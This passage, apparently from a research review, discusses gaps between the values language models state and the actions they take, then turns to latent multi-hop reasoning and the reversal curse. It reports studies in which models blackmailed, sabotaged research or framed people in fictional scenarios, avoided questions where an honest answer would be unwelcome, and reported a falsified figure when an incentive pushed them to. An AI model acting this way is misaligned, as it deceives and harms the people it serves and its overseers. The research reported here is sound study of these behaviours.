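Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models, using 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and several concrete scenarios per question. They measured how much the share of answers favouring a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

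Some of these changes are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a car swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but refused when the car would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the stated principle, but the general question asked only about sacrificing one person. Another general question asked whether *people* put looks before money when they choose a partner. A "yes" is a claim about human behaviour, not about the model's own preference.

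The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the value ranking from its comparisons and the one from its choices of action was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the stated ranking left out comparisons on which it had no clear preference. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

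A hypothetical choice also has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such choices are not revealed preferences, and they required 20 models to perform the tasks the models chose. In one experiment, each model saw two questions and had to answer the one it picked. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. The effect corresponds to picking such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. A test that assigns the questions would miss this avoidance, although the avoidance does not show that the models would have answered dishonestly.

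*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) turns value conflicts into tasks that a model carries out in simulated software environments. The models showed very different value profiles when given the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions.

### Four explanations for a gap

A model that chooses against a value it professes may have learned only to give the approved answer, without holding the value. It may hold the value but give more weight to something else, or it may not have noticed that the value applied. The questionnaire may also have measured something that the choice doesn't depend on, as with social power and delegating tasks. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the test at a time.

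| Change | The gap should shrink if |
|---|---|
| Ask for a judgement of the same case, not of an abstract value | the questionnaire measured something else |
| Remove the incentive to act against the value | something else outweighed the value |
| Name the value in the case | the model had not noticed that it applied |

If the gap remains after all three changes, the most likely explanation is that the model does not hold the value in a form that guides its actions. The experimenter also needs to show that the test can detect a change in behaviour, for example by ordering the model to break the rule.

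*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to this design, with a panel of 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency waiting time, which is 38 minutes. The hospital earns a bonus for a figure below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When the prompt put the model in Dana's role, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

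Reblitz-Richardson then looked at 136 scenarios selected because OLMo-3 broke the rule fairly often in them. The model's usual action went against its judgement in 19% of them. The share fell to 10% when he removed the incentive and rose to 58% when the prompt ordered the violation. About half of the gap between judgement and action therefore seems to come from the incentive, although the confidence interval for that drop runs from 0 to 19 percentage points. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave the forbidden option, put the incentive's effect at 5.4 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 8.6.

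The half of the gap that remained without an incentive doesn't prove that the model lacked the value. OLMo-3 wrote out its reasoning before judging but could give only a single letter when acting, and this difference alone could produce a gap. Rewording the question also changed which option it judged right in 30% of the selected scenarios, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on cases where four wordings led to the same judgement. On the sensitive measure, the incentive's effect was larger in these cases, at 7.9 points, which is evidence against unstable judgements as the cause.

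He also tested five models on 586 scenarios that he had not selected for their violations. The incentive widened the gap by 1.8 points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and he detected no effect in the other three. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same pretrained network as Meta's model, so the difference between them must come from the later training that turned the network into an assistant.

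### Does reasoning close the gap?

In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the two models with a gap reasoned about what was at stake before they acted. In the comparison condition, they restated the situation at similar length without evaluating it. Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of the forbidden option by 35 points in Llama-3.1 and 7.7 points in OLMo-3. Adding one sentence that named the norm to OLMo-3's restatement lowered that probability by 2.5 points, about a third as much as reasoning did. OLMo-3 may therefore behave as it does partly because it doesn't notice the norm. However, naming a norm can also hint at which answer the experimenter wants.

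Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found the opposite effect in three of four models, whose advice matched their stated values less after reasoning. They used 4,941 requests for advice that did not mention any values. Each model rated how far its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported. On a set of 500 requests, reasoning lowered the score for agreement between the ratings and the advice from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, with similar falls for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It raised the score from 0.477 to 0.498 for Gemini-3-Flash. Random labels would score about 0.30.

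These scores are hard to interpret as failures to act on values. Advice that did not mention a value counted as neutral towards it, so a short, sensible reply could disagree with the ratings just by leaving out most of the ten values. Reasoning also had different effects on the comparison in the two studies. Reblitz-Richardson's models reasoned before judging, so reasoning before acting made the two tasks more alike, whereas Rakshit and colleagues asked only for ratings, so reasoning before the advice had the opposite effect. This difference might explain much of the apparent conflict between the results.

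Reasoning can also make models less likely to act on the value behind a rule. In most of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, following the rule also protected people, so he added 264 in which following an approval procedure would harm someone who was not present. The model could follow the procedure, break it openly to prevent the harm, or contact the approver too late to help. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to prevent the harm in 140 of the 258 scenarios with a clear result, but after reasoning it did so in only 65. OLMo-3 also shifted towards following the procedure, while Llama-3.1 shifted towards contacting the approver. A test without such conflicts would have overstated the weight all three models gave to preventing harm.

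### Training on reasons and training on examples

Training data can show a model only the right action, or also explain why it is right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the two approaches on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They placed the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took such actions in 22% of cases.

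The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant did not take the unethical option, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant again avoided the unethical option but discussed its ethical reasons more fully. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

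The most efficient training data looked less like the test. It showed a user facing the dilemma and the assistant giving advice in line with Anthropic's written guidelines. Three million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included situations like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had not included situations like the test. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

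The results suggest that explained answers transfer better to unfamiliar cases, but they do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the plain examples also contained some reasoning. In one, the assistant rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity. Giving advice was not enough either, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as before training, when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the guidelines. A stricter experiment would keep the actions identical and vary only whether the reasons were relevant, irrelevant or absent. *NormGym* (2026) makes a related comparison. It trains models on 33 norms, either to choose permitted actions or to judge whether another agent's action breaks a norm, and tests them on 17 others.

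### Testing a model on its own guidelines

Anthropic's public guidelines, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), set out the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about this text, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories. They then tested whether the models could recall the guidelines' contents, how the models answered open-ended questions about values, and whether the models resorted to blackmail.

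Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not discuss the test situation. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly internalised the text rather than just memorised it. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than the fall in blackmail, because training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The recall and open-ended tests measure partly different things. When the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers, factual recall was clearly worse, but the open-ended answers changed much less.

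*SpecEval* (2025) measures how consistently each developer's models follow that developer's own published guidelines. Scores differed by nearly 20% between developers. In the main test, each model judged its own answers, so it could misread a guideline the same way when answering and when judging. Averaging the verdicts of judges from three companies gave similar scores, which makes this less of a concern.

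A model may also know the guidelines as facts about Claude without applying them to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered "what does Claude think" questions differently from "what do you think" questions. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

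## Combining two known facts without written reasoning

A model that knows how Claude should behave, and knows that it is Claude, must still combine these facts to know how it should behave. Researchers study this with simpler facts. To answer "In which town is the observatory that Teresa Obrecht directs?", a model has to combine the fact that Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory with the fact that the observatory is in Marnholt. The observatory is the *bridge entity*. It links the two facts, and the question describes it without naming it.

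A test of *latent reasoning*, which happens inside the network with no written steps, must prevent a chain of thought, because that would add the bridge to the model's prompt. Experimenters usually ask for the answer alone, limit reply length, and reject replies that include reasoning.

The expected score on two-step questions depends on how well the model recalls the single facts. If it recalls each fact 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and it always combines the facts it recalls, it should answer about 94% of two-step questions correctly (0.97 × 0.97). A much lower score suggests that the model has trouble combining the facts, because recall failures explain a drop of only about six percentage points.

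### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the *compositionality gap*. It covers only questions for which the model gives both facts correctly when asked for them separately:

gap = both facts right but combined answer wrong ÷ both facts right

The gap is one minus the closure rate for two-step questions, so a model that always combined its facts correctly would have a gap of zero. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

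*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on later models with 18 kinds of question, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. On four of these kinds, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. The gap also varied widely by subject, from 20% to 100% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.

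Reasoning models had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that reasons before it answers. Since o4-mini still had a gap even when it could work through the steps, failed latent reasoning probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's gap either.

### Right answers without the bridge

Correct answers can also mislead, because the model may not have combined the two facts. In the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the bridge is John Lennon. A model may answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying Lennon, because many texts mention her together with the song. It may also have read the answer to this exact question, or be guessing a common answer. Researchers call these *shortcuts*.

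Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by excluding questions whose first and last entities, such as the song and Ono, might have appeared together in training text. This filtering is difficult because training datasets are enormous and developers rarely publish them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) interpret Yang's results as showing that memorised answers can explain most, but not all, of the models' success without a chain of thought.

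Evidence from inside the network is similarly mixed. When Khandelwal and Pavlick had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite in the middle layers before the Spanish word appeared. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model gave correct answers both with and without a detectable intermediate result, and the presence of one was only weakly related to accuracy. The network may represent the director in a form that the method can't read, so a missing trace doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues also cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both two-step processing and shortcuts in the same model.

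### Leading models on real facts

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported tests that make shortcuts less likely by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Few texts would connect Tesla with that element. Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

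As a check, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 the individual steps separately, and it got 99.7% right. It answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly with written reasoning, but scores were far lower without it. The table shows results for two other models with and without *filler tokens*, which are tokens without useful content placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

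| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered only 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, and he estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

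A two-step question requires one connection between facts, and a three-step question requires two. If Gemini makes each connection 60% of the time, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-step questions correctly, which is close to the observed 34%. The same calculation gives 22% for four-step questions, but every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on them, so something besides accumulated errors seems to limit longer chains.

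In another of his comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right total for 89% of questions that asked it to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a total, it succeeded only 36% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 86% and 7%. Both models could usually recall two facts and add them, but they often failed when they had to use the total to recall a third fact.

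Newer models do better. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rated tasks by how long they take people. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. For frontier models, this length has doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts it between 8 minutes and an hour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly every question correctly on ten of the benchmarks.

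One of these benchmarks consists of chained look-ups. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on it, while Astra scored 100%, with chains of up to ten steps. A look-up task may supply its facts in the prompt, so this result doesn't show that Astra can connect ten facts from its weights. Informal trials with new questions about real facts suggest that Astra can sometimes manage four or five steps, compared with two or three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

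### How filler tokens help

A network passes every token through the same stack of layers, and each token can draw on the activations of earlier tokens. Filler tokens add positions at which the network can process the question before it has to answer, without adding layers or information.

Older commercial models gained nothing from filler such as a row of dots, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models do benefit. On two-step questions, such as asking for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as one would expect if the network uses these positions to work on what it has just read.

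To check that the models used what they computed at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of addition questions and copied the stored activations at those positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. In 13% of pairs, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

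DeepSeek V3 sometimes failed to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were detectable in its activations, but their sum was not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

The effect of filler varies between tasks. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points with 500 filler tokens, but its score on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming fell by 14 points with ten. Testing a model only with filler, or only without it, can therefore underestimate what it can do without written reasoning.

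### Two invented facts

Invented facts remove the shortcut problem. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all of these facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

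The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then varied where the facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Result without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
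| Both invented, given in the prompt | Above chance |
| First fact invented, second fact real | About 20% correct |

The success with shared documents could be a shortcut, because training on both facts together can link Russ directly to Showing. The last row is better evidence of latent reasoning. Llama 3 8B learned, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would get about 64% of the two-step questions right if it recalled the facts independently and always combined them. It got only 20% right, but no text could have connected the fictional person with the creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

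Fine-tuning might store facts in an unusual way that makes them hard to combine. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They invented biographies of 100,000 people and gave each person a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text contained only single facts. For the other group, it also contained combinations, such as the birthday of someone's friend, often without naming the friend.

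Models trained only on single facts recalled about 97% of them but answered only about 1% of two-step questions, compared with the 94% expected if they recalled each fact independently. Adding combinations of facts to the training data improved accuracy only on questions about people who appeared in those combinations. The best mixture of training formats raised two-step accuracy for these people to 76%, or 78% in a model with a more modern design. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%, even though the model that reached 76% recalled 82% of single facts about them, which would predict about 67% on two-step questions. Accuracy on three-step questions remained at 1% to 2% for both groups.

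Even the accuracy of 0.76 may overstate how well the model combined facts. The fine-tuning questions did not include the people tested, but the earlier training text included combined facts about them, and the model may have memorized some of these whole. This suspicion is supported by the finding that combinations omitting the friend's name, like the test questions, raised accuracy to 0.54 or more, while combinations that always named the friend did not help on their own. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

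### Which fact needs the practice?

Karmim and colleagues kept the two groups separate, so people who never appeared in a combination had only friends who never appeared in one. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the first fact, the second fact or both must have appeared in combinations. In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 facts in an artificial language and on 273,600 two-step combinations that used only 95% of those facts. They tested new combinations of every type. The last column of the table shows the results for a modified network that runs its layers twice.

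| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | Perfect | 100% |
| Never used | Used in combinations | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Never used | Near chance | 97% |
| Never used | Never used | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network could combine two facts even if the first had never been part of a combination before, but it failed if the second had never been part of one.

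This pattern fits the puzzling results of Balesni and colleagues. When they combined an invented fact with a real one, the real fact came second. Ordinary text often describes things without naming them, so a model has probably practiced using facts about Scala as the second step. When both facts were invented, the model had never used the second one that way. If this explanation is right, models should fail when the real fact comes first and the invented one second. A model that learned an invented fact about Scala's creator, such as the name of his boat, should be unable to name the boat when a question describes him only as the creator of Scala.

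### Why the second step fails

Models may fail to combine two facts because their layers run in a fixed order. If a model identifies the bridge in layer 20 but stores the fact about it in layer 10, it has the bridge too late to use that fact. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had the necessary facts and could combine them if the bridge reached the earlier layers.

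Retrieving the first fact too late can't alone explain why the models fail with invented facts. If training placed facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues found that they performed only at chance. They also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. Training the network to represent the bridge partway through didn't work either. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

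They propose that the problem is how the model represents the bridge, "Hay". The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learns who Russ married, and to start from "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that leads to the output "Hay" may not work as a starting point for looking up Hay's birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for a similar mismatch. Their network's lower layers identified the bridge correctly even when the final answer was wrong. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only turn the result into a word. For a two-step question, the upper layers must look up the second fact themselves, starting from an internal pattern. They learn to do this only for facts that training has used as second steps. Performance improved greatly when the researchers trained the upper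 layers on the missing facts in the form of internal patterns, without adding new two-step examples. This experiment supports the explanation more strongly than a correlation would.

Another solution is to loop the network, sending its result through the same layers a second time so that it can use the layers that recall single facts twice. When the researchers switched from the artificial language to sentences about real entities, looped networks still correctly answered 62% to 79% of questions whose second fact had never been part of a combination. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops too, which might help explain its results, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates the effect of looping.

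A loop doesn't always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (November 2026), Zhang and Chen tested a looped and a standard network on entities that had never served as bridges. Neither network answered more than 1.2% of the questions correctly. Both had less practice than the networks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which trained on about seven combinations for every fact used in combinations, compared with two or four in Zhang and Chen's study.

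Zhang and Chen then built a looped network that turns its top prediction for the bridge back into a word before the second pass, much as a written step would. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions got almost every question right.

Language models, however, learn to predict every word. After "Anna's mother's", the next word might be "birthplace", but it won't be the mother's name. Ordinary training can therefore steer a network away from identifying the mother when it needs to. One version never learned to combine facts under this kind of training. Another reached an average peak accuracy of 78%, but its accuracy then fell, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. It could still recall both facts, and the failure arose in the second step. These networks have only a few million parameters, so the results show that ordinary training can undermine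 latent reasoning, but not that it does so in large models.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained networks on chains of two, three and four steps. The training data required grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers required grew linearly. Both could contribute to the collapse that Greenblatt saw at four steps.

### When both facts are in the prompt

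Moderately large models can fail to combine facts even when they can read them in the prompt and don't have to retrieve anything from the weights, which suggests that these explanations are incomplete. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. A prompt gave the birth years of three people and then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three.

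Guessing among the three years would score 33%, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter models with the standard Transformer design, which scored about 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't combine the facts, they combined them on about a quarter of the questions. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet without the unrelated text, all the models found a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

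The ability seems to develop late in training and with scale. Llama 3 8B, which did combine invented facts in its prompt, is about the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but Meta trained it on far more text and then fine-tuned it as an assistant. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt contained tables of the necessary facts and repeated the material. It scored much lower without the tables, which must be largely because it had to retrieve the facts from its weights.

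### General ability or practice?

The evidence suggests that a model that succeeds with real facts can also combine some facts that never appeared together in training, but not all the facts it knows. Llama 3 8B, for example, connected fictional people with real facts. Success with a combination that training never included is called *compositional transfer*. But the experiments with networks trained from scratch suggest that it works only when training has already used the second fact in combinations.

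For real facts, researchers can rarely tell how much practice a model has had. Greenblatt's unusual pairings make it unlikely that a model has memorised the answers, but they don't rule out practice with the second step. The bridge in his questions is usually a number, and readers often have to work out numbers from descriptions in text. A model that can go from a number to an element may do worse when the bridge is an obscure person, even if it knows both facts equally well. Comparing famous bridges with obscure ones, while keeping recall of the single facts equal, would help measure how much practice matters.

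A model can also fail to combine two facts that it knows. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts learned both facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but could not use one to reach the other within the network. This limitation matters most for newly taught facts, which a model may recall perfectly when asked but fail to use in any answer it gives without written reasoning.

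## Reversing and comparing facts learned in training

A model can fail to answer a question that depends on only one fact it has learned. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Teresa Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory" may be unable to answer "Who directs the Karsay Observatory?", where the answer is the beginning of the learned sentence instead of the end. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" could not supply A when given B.

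Their main experiment used invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the researchers paired them at random. The training sentences always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of reversible sentences. After fine-tuning GPT-3, the researchers asked it about the first two groups in new wordings.

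| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. In reversed tests where the prompt gave a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models and a larger dataset did not help.

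Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name the parents of popular celebrities 79% of the time. When the researchers asked it to name a child of each parent it had correctly identified, it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The two percentages understate the gap, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. The cause is less certain here than with invented facts, since the researchers could not check how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first.

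### Why the backward link is missing

When a model trains on "Teresa Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory", its weights change so that "Karsay" becomes more likely after "Teresa Obrecht directs the". It never has to produce "Obrecht" from "Karsay", because her name comes first. Training therefore raises P(Karsay | Obrecht), whereas the reversed question needs P(Obrecht | Karsay). Bayes' rule connects the two:

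P(Obrecht | Karsay) = P(Karsay | Obrecht) × P(Obrecht) ÷ P(Karsay)

In principle, a model could answer the reversed question using only the forward link, but it would have to compare Obrecht with every other candidate. A network that answers immediately has no obvious way to do this. It needs a stored link from Karsay to Obrecht, and training on the sentence doesn't reward it for forming one.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer network. Training on "A is B" strengthened the weight from A to B but not from B to A, and the probability of A given B never rose above chance. Wang and Sun (2025) suggest in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that another cause is networks representing the same concept inconsistently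 and mixing it up with others. Balesni and colleagues made a similar proposal about bridge entities.

A fair test needs a reversed question that follows from the original fact. "A is B" is only shorthand for such facts, so swapping A and B does not always work. "Dogs are mammals" reverses to "mammals include dogs", not "mammals are dogs", and "Alice's husband is Bob" reverses to "Bob's wife is Alice". The question should also have a single answer, or the scoring should accept any correct one. Many people share a birthday, so a model asked who was born on a given date may correctly name someone other than the expected person.

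### The same facts in the prompt

Models easily reverse facts stated in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters, almost always did so correctly. The test requires little more than copying a name, since the prompt contains no competing facts about the person.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same data. They then checked which of four names the model gave the highest probability for each description. With the data in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always gave higher probability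 to names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

The prompt's advantage was smaller for nonsense facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to reach "eagles are a type of bird". It may get there by loose association rather than inference, so above-chance reversal in such a dataset is weak evidence of a backward link.

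As in the closure tests, success with the prompt shows that the model can carry out the inference. After fine-tuning, it also has the information, because it can answer in the original order, but it cannot retrieve that information in the reverse order. This problem does not arise when the fact is in the prompt, because the model can match the description and pick out the name beside it.

Because models draw inferences better from text in the prompt than from text they were fine-tuned on, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning text. This raised the fine-tuned model's score on the celebrities to about the level of the prompted model's. But as with deductive closure training, the fine-tuned model had read the reversed facts and didn't have to derive them.

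### Perfect recall, poor manipulation

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested a wider range of simple operations in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, published at ICLR in 2025. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A typical biography, of Anya Briar Forger, gives her date of birth (October 2, 1996), birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work.

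Varied training text improved even simple recall. Models that read five biographies of each person, with different wordings and sentence orders, could learn to answer questions about single facts with an average accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 9.7% for models that read only one biography per person. The researchers used the varied text for the harder tests so that poor recall could not explain the failures.

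They fine-tuned a model on questions about up to half of the people and tested it on the other half. Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even month, or in a later month than someone else. Others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of the 100 majors, which the model had to learn from the questions. The model either answered at once or first wrote down the relevant months or majors, a very short chain of thought. These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

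| Question | Baseline | Answer at once | Write the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the even-month question rose from 60.4% after training on 2,500 people to 95.3% after 50,000, so Allen-Zhu and Li go too far when they write that models fail it. The model could learn the task, but it needed a lot of practice to sort only 12 months into two groups. It did fail at comparing majors, where accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. In both tasks the model has to use a fact that the question leaves out, much as it must supply the bridge entity in a two-step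 question.

Training the model to write the facts down before answering did not help it answer without writing them down. Even when its training included both kinds of answer, it scored only 55.0% on comparing majors if it had to answer immediately. It could also struggle to give only part of a fact. A model that recited Forger's full date of birth might not be able to give the year alone, because in training the year had always followed the month and day.

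GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It correctly gave the birth dates of 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but it was right only 50.7% of the time when it had to say, without reasoning, whether they were born in an even month. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right 81.6% of the time across all pairs and 52.3% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference reflects how much training data GPT-4 had seen. Another possible explanation is that knowing roughly when each person was born is enough for most comparisons, but not for those within one decade.

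The model did worst on *inverse search*, the researchers' name for the reversal task. They gave it all six facts about a person and asked only for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to 0%, even though they had trained the model on the same kind of question for half the population. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies so that some facts came before the name.

GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with famous texts. It gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Most people would also struggle to recall the previous sentence, so the researchers tried well-known Chinese couplets too, which they consider easy for many school leavers in China. GPT-4 gave the second line from the first 66.5% of the time, and the first from the second 7.3% of the time.

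### What written reasoning repairs

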